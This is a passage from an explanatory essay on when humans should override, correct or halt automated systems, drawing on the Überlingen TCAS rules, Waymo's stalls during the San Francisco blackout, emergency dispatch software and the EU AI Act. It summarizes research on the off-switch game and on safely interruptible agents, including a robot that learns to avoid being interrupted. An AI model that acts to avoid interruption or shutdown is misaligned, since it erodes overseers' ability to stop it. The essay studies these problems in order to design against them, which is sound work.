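International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures in force that night already barred controllers from trying to modify an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Zurich controller did not knowingly break this rule. The only report came from the Boeing, 13 seconds before the collision, while the Airbus was calling him on another frequency, and he could not follow the rule without knowing that it had begun to apply.

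The pilots' half of the rule changed more. In October 2002 the BFU urged ICAO to require crews to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller said. By 2006 ICAO's procedures required this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, according to the copy in the *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic.

In Britain, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires crews to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". ICAO's procedures also suspend the controller's responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre. This is fairer to the controller than the arrangement in Austin was to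 the remote agent, who had to answer quickly and could lose certification over a mistake.

Regulators have disagreed about whether the controller may still describe the situation to the crew. In 2006 ICAO forbade the controller to change the flight path but required him to give traffic information "as appropriate". He could correct the crew's belief about where the other aircraft was without changing their manoeuvre, which is very close to a correction that leaves the outcome unchanged. The corresponding British sentence no longer mentions traffic information. The American controllers' rule, *2-1-28. TCAS Resolution Advisories*, forbids instructions that contradict the advisory but still calls for traffic advisories and warnings about terrain.

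The British wording seems wiser when the information is about the other aircraft's position. A crew can follow "climb" without knowing where the threat is. Describing its position therefore cannot improve the manoeuvre, so under the break-even rule there is no benefit to outweigh the risk of a mistake. The Tupolev's crew spent part of their last 20 seconds working out where the Boeing was. A warning about a mountain is different because it could give the crew a reason not to obey TCAS.

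### Showing controllers the advisory

Controllers usually learn of an advisory from pilots who are busy avoiding a collision. In *ACAS Improvements* (2003), the international pilots' federation IFALPA asked for advisories to appear on controllers' screens as well. Such a display lets controllers see TCAS advisories but not change them, although they can still talk to the crew.

EUROCONTROL tested the idea in a simulator in late 2005. Twelve controllers from four European centres worked in pairs through 48 runs, each of which included a resolution advisory. In half the runs, an alert with an arrow or line showed them the advisory, and in the other half, they had only the pilots' reports. The pilots reported promptly in some runs and only after the conflict was over in others.

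| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions that contradicted an advisory | 0 | 2 |
| Runs with a loss of separation after the advisory | 8 | 8 |
| Runs in which the controller gave traffic information | 5 | 12 |

Both contradictory instructions occurred in runs without the display, which is only weak evidence that the display helps. If it made no difference, this would still happen about one time in four.

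The details weaken the evidence further. In one run, a TCAS advisory to climb put an aircraft on course for a third aircraft. The pilot reported the advisory, and the controller told him to descend anyway. A display of the advisory would have added little, since the controller already knew about it. He was also right about the new danger. TCAS had begun to react to the third aircraft and soon issued an advisory to descend.

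The other run followed the pattern of the aircraft climbing to 31,000 feet. TCAS ordered the aircraft above it to climb towards a third one. The pilot took 23 seconds to report this, and during that time the controller told him to stay level. This was the only case in which the display would clearly have given the controller information that he or she needed.

The equal number of separation losses is also discouraging, because all of them were new conflicts that arose from the avoiding manoeuvre, where advance notice should have helped. With the display, controllers remembered more about encounters caused by a pilot's or controller's error, but not about those caused by a fast climb or descent. EUROCONTROL found no sign that the display distracted controllers from other aircraft, but the test was too easy to reveal much, since they answered 67 of 80 unrelated requests correctly and on time.

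Controllers gave traffic information in 5 runs, down from 12, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The display seems to have made them speak less, even though it did not reduce their authority. This is an improvement only if crews benefit more from fewer interruptions than from the traffic information.

HindSight (2008), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, describes some controllers who wanted the display as soon as possible and others who thought it would create more problems than it solved. One objection was that a controller who sees an advisory may assume that the crew are following it and that he is no longer responsible for keeping them apart from other aircraft. With the display, the controller at Überlingen would have seen an advisory to climb beside an aircraft that was descending. IFALPA added that an avoiding manoeuvre could be well under way before the controller's screen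 showed it.

In *Why display TCAS resolution advisories at controller working positions*, Licu (2015), who headed a safety unit at EUROCONTROL, reports a fear that the display would tempt controllers to intervene when they must not. Licu also writes that, after a collision, a court might blame a control centre either for having the information or for withholding it from its staff.

Some centres have switched the display on, but the early adopters use it "for information only". Their controllers say they don't particularly need it, but almost none would want to lose it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) describes simulations in Germany which showed that the display was feasible but did not establish the best procedure or the benefit to safety. Controllers still typically learn of advisories only when pilots report them, according to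 SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025).

### Better and faster data

A rule of silence makes sense when the system has more information than the person and gets it sooner. TCAS reassesses an encounter every second and has more accurate altitudes than the controller's radar, according to SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers. In the 35 seconds after an advisory, the Zurich controller would have seen about three new radar pictures. A controller may have information that TCAS lacks, such as where a climbing aircraft will level off, but a crew cannot wait while he compares it with the system's data.

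Robotaxis meet this condition only for moments at a time. The Cruise car responded to its crash faster than any remote operator could have, but its sensors had a poor view of the woman. A car that has stopped and sent a question to remote staff, as the Waymo did beside the school bus, no longer needs an answer within a second or two, so staff who stayed silent would be withholding help that it has time to use.

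In an emergency call, the software and the supervisor work from the same call. The Copenhagen software recognised cardiac arrests faster, but the dispatchers raised far fewer false alarms and could ask the caller another question. Hospital staff have an even stronger case for speaking up, because a nurse at the bedside can see that a child has changed colour while the data feed lags.

### Coordinating everyone involved

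TCAS gives complementary orders to two crews who cannot consult each other. A controller who redirects one crew disrupts the coordination that protects both. The controller's instruction does not pass through TCAS, so the system cannot give the other crew a matching order in advance.

A robotaxi has no such arrangement with the people around it. The Waymo in Austin had to infer what the bus was doing from lights and stop arms, and it had no agreed plan with the drivers who passed it. A person who corrects the car's reading therefore doesn't disrupt an agreed plan, although a sudden change of direction could still surprise other drivers.

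A dispatch system does coordinate, since it assigns many ambulances to many callers. If the supervisor radios a crew and sends them elsewhere without updating the system, the software may assign an ambulance that is no longer available. That is a good reason to forbid private redirections, but not to forbid her from changing "fall" to "cardiac arrest" in the system itself, where the software can take the new label into account for every ambulance.

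Most hospital alerts concern one patient and go to staff who can talk to one another. When a doctor disputes a sepsis warning, no other patient's team is relying on that doctor to follow it.

### Established reliability

The BFU argues that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it and obey its advisories. A pilot who second-guesses one endangers people in the other aircraft as well as his own. Regulators need good evidence that the system works to demand that crews obey it.

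TCAS had a known flaw. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its orders only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so the Tupolev's order to climb never became an order to descend. Licu writes that engineers already knew of this problem, and that 13 years after the collision Europe had only recently finished installing the version that fixes it. The rule was still defensible in the meantime, because the flaw mattered most when a crew disobeyed, and telling pilots to use their own judgement would have created more of those encounters.

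A reliable system also does not have to classify every event correctly. An unnecessary TCAS order usually results in a small change of height, and the rules require crews to deviate no further than they must. Such an order can be more dangerous, as in the run where an unnecessary climb led towards a third aircraft.

None of the systems in the other fields has earned comparable trust. Most of the Copenhagen alerts were false alarms, Waymo's update did not stop its cars from passing school buses, and the kidney model in Toronto failed its first silent trial. Better versions might earn it, but each would need testing in live use. TCAS faces the same requirement, since ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced standards for a successor, ACAS X, in 2022.

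### When two authorities are worse than one

Adding a second authority can do harm even if it is more accurate than the first. Suppose that in 1,000 conflicts between aircraft, TCAS alone would fail to prevent 10 collisions and controllers alone would fail to prevent 5. If both give orders, their orders may clash in 100 of the conflicts. If the crews then steer both aircraft the same way in 20 of those 100, there are 20 collisions, twice as many as with TCAS alone.

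This is a reason to have a single authority, but that authority need not be the machine. A rule that crews must always obey the controller would also have prevented the collision at Überlingen. Regulators chose TCAS because its data are better and arrive faster, and because it still works when a controller is looking at another screen.

When the supervisor corrects a label, the software still chooses the ambulance and the crew receive only one order. If she radios the crew a different address while the software is directing them, they have two conflicting orders. The city should decide in advance which of these prevails, as regulators did for pilots, but it can safely let her keep correcting labels.

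A remote agent's answer likewise goes into the robotaxi's software, which makes the final choice. A conflict is more likely to arise when a police officer waves the car back while the agent suggests a path forward. The officer can see the road directly, so a rule requiring the agent to defer to the officer would be sensible. That rule would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was the only person advising the car.

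Hospital alerts usually advise a clinician who has sole authority to act, so neither the alert nor the clinician needs to be silenced. That would change if software controlled a patient's drug pump and a doctor could adjust the dose by hand at the same time. Both might respond to the same fall in blood pressure, and the patient could receive two corrections. The hospital would need a rule about which one gives way, and the doctor would need to see at the bedside that the software had already acted.

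## Kill switches and the harm of stopping

When a doctor and software are both adjusting the same drug pump, the doctor can end the conflict by switching the software off. The supervisor in the emergency call could likewise switch off the dispatch system. A *kill switch* stops a system without correcting its interpretation, so "fall" would stay on her screen and she would have to handle the rest of the call herself.

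Stopping an automated system takes less knowledge than intervening in other ways. The supervisor has to know that the man's heart has stopped before she can correct the label, and which ambulance would be better before she can override the dispatch. She only has to know that something is wrong to press a kill switch. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless car heading for a river can sensibly press "stop" without knowing whether the car has misclassified the water as road or is following a bad map.

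An operator can correct a system's error without changing its action, but halting the system ends that action. A halt leaves the outcome unchanged only if the system had nothing useful or harmful left to do, in which case there was no reason to halt it. An operator who halts a system because it made a harmless misreading therefore stops a correct action and has to replace it with something at least as good.

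### Where a system can safely stop

A halted system is in a *safe state* if it causes no further harm. Some systems can reach one much more easily than others.

A stationary car can't run anyone over, but other drivers can hit it, and it can block an ambulance. The safest place to stop is usually somewhere else, so the car has to drive there using software that somebody has just judged faulty. The Cruise car dragged a woman along the road because it was pulling over after a crash.

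When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith thinks the definition should include a minimum standard. If a car merely pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith says it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, for cars that still need a person to take over when asked.

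If a ventilator stops while a patient depends on it, the patient may suffer brain damage within minutes unless somebody pumps air into the lungs with a hand-operated bag. Suppose software adjusts the ventilator's rate and pressure, and a nurse sees that the software has misclassified a cough as an attempt to breathe. She needs a switch that halts the software but keeps the pump running at settings a doctor has already chosen. Designers therefore have to decide which part of a machine a kill switch stops.

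In a dispatch centre, the safe state is a person taking over the call. Halting the system for one caller might add half a minute to the call while the supervisor repeats questions the caller has already answered. Halting it for the whole city is much worse, because if the software is handling 20 calls at once and six people are on duty, 14 callers will have to wait for someone to answer. The city also has to decide what a halt does to ambulances already on the road. If it cancels their orders, the man in the kitchen loses the help that was coming, so the last order should stand until a person changes it.

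### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis began stopping in the road, although nobody had pressed a kill switch.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car would first send a remote agent a request to confirm this. According to a company statement that Smith quotes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

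The fullest official account is a report by the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, of a hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. One or more of the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives a total of almost 1,600, but this is the number of stops lasting two minutes or more, so the same car could be counted more than once.

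Waymo's share of responsibility for the disruption is disputed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible for the city's traffic as a whole, since human drivers also get stuck when the lights fail, but it is a weaker defence of a driverless car that stood in front of a fire engine with nobody inside to move it.

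The requests for confirmation closely resembled the outcome-neutral corrections that the supervisor might make. An agent who replied "yes, treat it as a four-way stop" would have told the car to do what its software already prescribed, but waiting for that reply held up everyone behind the car.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 agents are on duty, roughly the number Waymo later gave, and that each request takes 30 seconds. They can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes. Some of the waiting cars will block others, which may then send their own requests. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from that evening, and suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays spiral.

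Koopman, the vehicle-safety expert who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Stopping to request help is a sensible rule for a single car on an ordinary day. It becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once, because the same people are supposed to get them all moving again.

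Waymo then deliberately suspended the service, which a spokeswoman announced a little after 7 p.m. (Mission Local, 2025). The company told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. This kill switch had a safe state built in, since the cars left the junctions before they stopped, but it would have done more good if used earlier.

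Even a parked car may not stay in a safe state for long. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes about a dozen Waymos caught in holiday traffic, some until their batteries ran out. Once its battery is flat, a stopped car can no longer move aside for a fire engine and needs a tow truck.

### The off-switch game

Waymo's cars waited for a person's approval even when their own software had a reasonable plan. Whether a machine should do so is the subject of a mathematical model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot doesn't know *U*, but the human does. The robot has three choices:

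- It can act at once, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the dispatch software is deciding whether to divert an ambulance from one patient to another. It calculates a 70% chance that diverting it does 10 points of good and a 30% chance that it does 20 points of harm.

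| Choice | If the diversion helps (70%) | If it harms (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a supervisor who is never wrong | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the supervisor allows the good diversions and blocks the bad ones. The result holds for any probabilities:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the average value of letting a rational human decide. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, its average is at least as large as the average of either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision worse, which also underlies Howard's value of information. If the software is certain that the diversion helps, both sides are equal and waiting gains nothing.

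Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is equally likely to give the wrong verdict whether the diversion is good or bad. The table compares the uncertain software with a more confident version, which calculates only a 5% chance of harm.

| | 30% chance of harm | 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 8.5 |
| Wait for someone who is never wrong | 7 | 9.5 |
| Wait for someone who is wrong 10% of the time | 5.7 | 8.45 |
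| Wait for someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.4 |

The uncertain software should wait unless the supervisor is wrong more than 46% of the time. For the confident software, the limit is 9.5%. A supervisor who is wrong 20% of the time therefore improves the uncertain software's results but worsens the confident software's, because she blocks many of its good diversions and prevents very few bad ones.

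Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The supervisor allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable supervisor. If *β* is 10, she allows a diversion worth 10 points 73% of the time, and one that does 20 points of harm only 12% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 4.4 points to the uncertain software and 6.8 to the confident software, so the confident software should still act without her. Their example is a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

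These calculations depend on the software's probabilities being right. If the software is overconfident, the calculations will undervalue the supervisor when she is most needed, so a city should base its rule for waiting on the system's measured record.

The model also shows why a false label is not enough reason to press a kill switch. *U* is the value of the action, which here is sending the ambulance. A supervisor who halts the system because the label "fall" is false assumes that sending the ambulance was also a mistake, which doesn't follow.

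The model measures *U* relative to stopping, so "off" has a value of 0 even when stopping causes harm. If a poor ventilator setting scores 40 for the patient and no ventilation scores −100, then *U* for the poor setting is 140. A better setting might score higher still, but the basic game leaves out that option because the human can only allow the action or stop it.

### The price of asking and private information

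Waiting carries no penalty in the original game, but it did considerable harm during the blackout. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for the machine's question and the human's oversight. If the machine asks and the human lets it carry on, the result is the same as if it had never asked, minus the penalty for asking. Asking is worthwhile only when the human's corrections improve the result enough to offset both penalties.

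In the example above, the confident software gains one point by asking someone who is never wrong. If waiting loses it more than one point, it should act without asking. A robotaxi's software could follow a similar rule and send fewer questions as the queue gets longer, provided that its own plan is safe enough. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's confirmation process dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars to send requests.

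The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code to delete files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

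| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. Their average score is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Old code can do little damage, so the assistant gains more by running it than by leaving the choice to a user who can't tell whether the code is old or new.

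Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make every decision. That supports letting a collision-warning system command a crew when it has all the controller's relevant information. It doesn't settle who should decide on an emergency call, where the supervisor may have spoken to a neighbour and the software may be tracking every ambulance in the city. In some of their examples, giving the human some of the information she lacks makes it best for the machine to consult her less often.

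In the 2026 oversight game, the human can infer that the machine has seen a warning sign if it asks her only in those cases, but she learns nothing from being asked if it asks every time. Likewise, remote agents who receive hundreds of routine requests to confirm a dark traffic light cannot tell from the request alone which car has a fire engine behind it.

### Interruptions that leave learning unaffected

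Repeated halts can also change how a system behaves later. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside, because its owners care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk to the door, going outside now earns 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, which its owners never intended.

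"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of a feature of the world. During the interruption, the robot follows a substitute rule, such as "stop moving", but it should still learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. An agent that does this in the long run is *safely interruptible*.

Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. Suppose the robot has just stepped outside and gets no immediate reward for doing so. From there, its best action is worth 10 points, and going back in is worth 2. It counts later rewards at 90% of their value. A person then forces it back in.

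- *Q-learning* values the step outside by the best action available next, at 0.9 × 10 = 9 points.
- *Sarsa*, another standard method, values it by the action the robot actually took next, at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points.

The interruption therefore lowers Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

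One of those conditions is awkward for an emergency, because it means the stop button won't always work while the agent is learning. If someone always interrupts the agent in the same place, it may never find out what lies beyond that place, so the theory lets some presses fail. The chance that a press works rises towards certainty over time. A hospital could not accept a stop button that fails on one press in 20, so it would have to train the system in a setting where a failed press hurts nobody.

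A safe interruption is almost the reverse of an outcome-neutral intervention.

| Intervention | What the system does now | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruption | Changes | Unaffected in the long run |
| Ordinary halt | Changes | May change, if the halt affects its training data |
| Outcome-neutral correction | Stays the same | May change, if developers train it on the new label |
| Note in a separate file | Stays the same | Stays the same until someone uses the note |

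If the supervisor halts a call instead of correcting its label, the developers have to decide what to do with the unfinished record. Deleting these records would skew the training data toward easy calls, because supervisors will tend to halt the most confusing ones. Orseau and Armstrong give a similar warning about removing interrupted episodes from a robot's training.

### What Article 14 requires

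Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists among an overseer's powers the ability to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The button or procedure must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state", in the wording published by the European Commission, but the provider has to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 does not define a safe state, so a provider of dispatch software could argue that its system is safe once it stops issuing orders, even if nobody is free to answer the phones. That would be a poor reading, because the rule's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may rule out a button that stops the ventilator's pump, since such a button would be neither.

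The amending law that delayed these duties sets different start dates for different systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches responders | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, though the Commission may limit the duty where product law protects people equally well |
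| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in products on a separate list, which includes motor vehicles. In Europe, vehicle law would instead require a robotaxi to have a safe way to stop. Because of the gap for older systems, a city that installs dispatch software in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the law required a stop button. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards meant to show providers how to comply.

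### Stopping part of a process

A person with only a stop button can either end the process or let it run. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a third option, in which the person temporarily changes part of what a system does while the rest stays active.

Herrmann's example is the automatic braking system in a lorry. When cars join a motorway close in front, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off. They then sometimes forget to switch it back on, which makes a serious collision more likely. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which the system comes back on and signals that it has.

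He ranks such interventions by the mental effort they take. Applied to the emergency call, the six levels might look like this:

1. The supervisor pauses the system until the caller has answered one more question.
2. She takes over the choice of ambulance for this call.
3. She changes the label or a rule for this call only.
4. She changes a rule to see what effect it has.
5. She changes how the system will handle a type of call for the rest of the night.
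6. She changes several linked decisions at once, such as those for ambulances and hospital beds.

Correcting the label "fall" belongs at the third level. Herrmann also argues that if restarting a system is slow or expensive, people avoid the stop button and put up with the system's mistakes or work around them. A supervisor who can only halt the software might ignore a wrong label until the harm is obvious.

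Herrmann derived the levels from theory, mostly about how people plan their actions, rather than from experiments, and acknowledges that no empirical studies have yet established what a good interface for such interventions requires. Emergencies are also a hard test for the proposal, because a supervisor choosing among six kinds of intervention may take longer than one with a single red button, and a pause that ends automatically could return control to the software while the problem remains. The lower levels seem suitable for live calls, but the experiments in levels four to six should usually wait.

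Frequent interventions are a sign that the system needs to change. Herrmann suggests reconfiguring it for motorway entrances if drivers suspend the brakes at every one.

### Who may press the switch

Anyone on a factory floor may hit the emergency stop on a conveyor belt, because a needless halt rarely hurts anybody, but few people should be able to stop a ventilator. The more harm a needless halt would do, the more strictly a city or hospital should limit who can stop the system, and the stronger the evidence it should require from them.

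A version of the break-even rule gives the standard of evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the system's action is dangerous, *A* the harm that a halt prevents if it is, and *L* the harm that a halt does if the action was sound. The halt is worthwhile when

*q* > *L* / (*A* + *L*)

Suppose that stopping a bad dispatch saves 40 points and stopping a good one loses 5. The supervisor should halt the system if she thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the dispatch is bad. Suppose also that the software mislabels 200 calls in 10,000 and sends the wrong ambulance to 20 of them. A mislabelled call then has a 10% chance of a bad dispatch, just below the threshold. If she halted every mislabelled call, she would stop nine good dispatches for each bad one. She could usually tell whether a dispatch was bad by looking at which ambulance had left, so she should check that before halting the system.

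Halting one call and suspending the whole system need separate rules. The supervisor listening to a call is the only person who can halt it in time, so she should not need anyone's permission. A suspension affects every caller, and whoever orders it must know how many staff can answer the phones, so that decision belongs with a duty manager, perhaps with a second person's agreement. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but waiting for a second person would take too long in a single emergency call.

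Outsiders may have the best evidence that a system needs to stop. In San Francisco, firefighters could see which cars were in their way, but emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo 31 times, spending almost three hours on the phone, according to GSMinfo. The mayor could not reach the company at first. When he eventually wrote to one of its chief executives demanding that it suspend service, Waymo complied. A city that lets a company run thousands of cars on its streets should have a direct line to someone who can clear a street or suspend the fleet, and who must respond within a set time.

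A direct switch for the city would be faster but riskier. An official, or a criminal who got hold of the password, could recreate the blackout by freezing every car at once. The city's control should therefore make cars clear an area and park, but leave them able to move for emergency crews.

A switch that works on one car in an empty car park may fail when a thousand cars need it at once. After the blackout, Koopman urged regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal car-safety regulator, wanted backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, Cyprus Mail reported. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. At the March hearing, Waymo described new training and a system for prioritising urgent problems,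 but SFCTA reports that the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. Without those figures, the city cannot tell whether the changes are enough.

A dispatch centre could test its kill switch on a quiet night, with extra staff at the phones. It would halt the software without warning the supervisors, time how long each caller waits for a person, and check that ambulances already on the road keep going. Since a real failure may come during a storm, the centre should also replay a busy night in a simulator. Staff also need to practise switching the software back on. After an hour's halt, its list of free ambulances will be out of date, and its first order could go to a crew that already has a patient on board.
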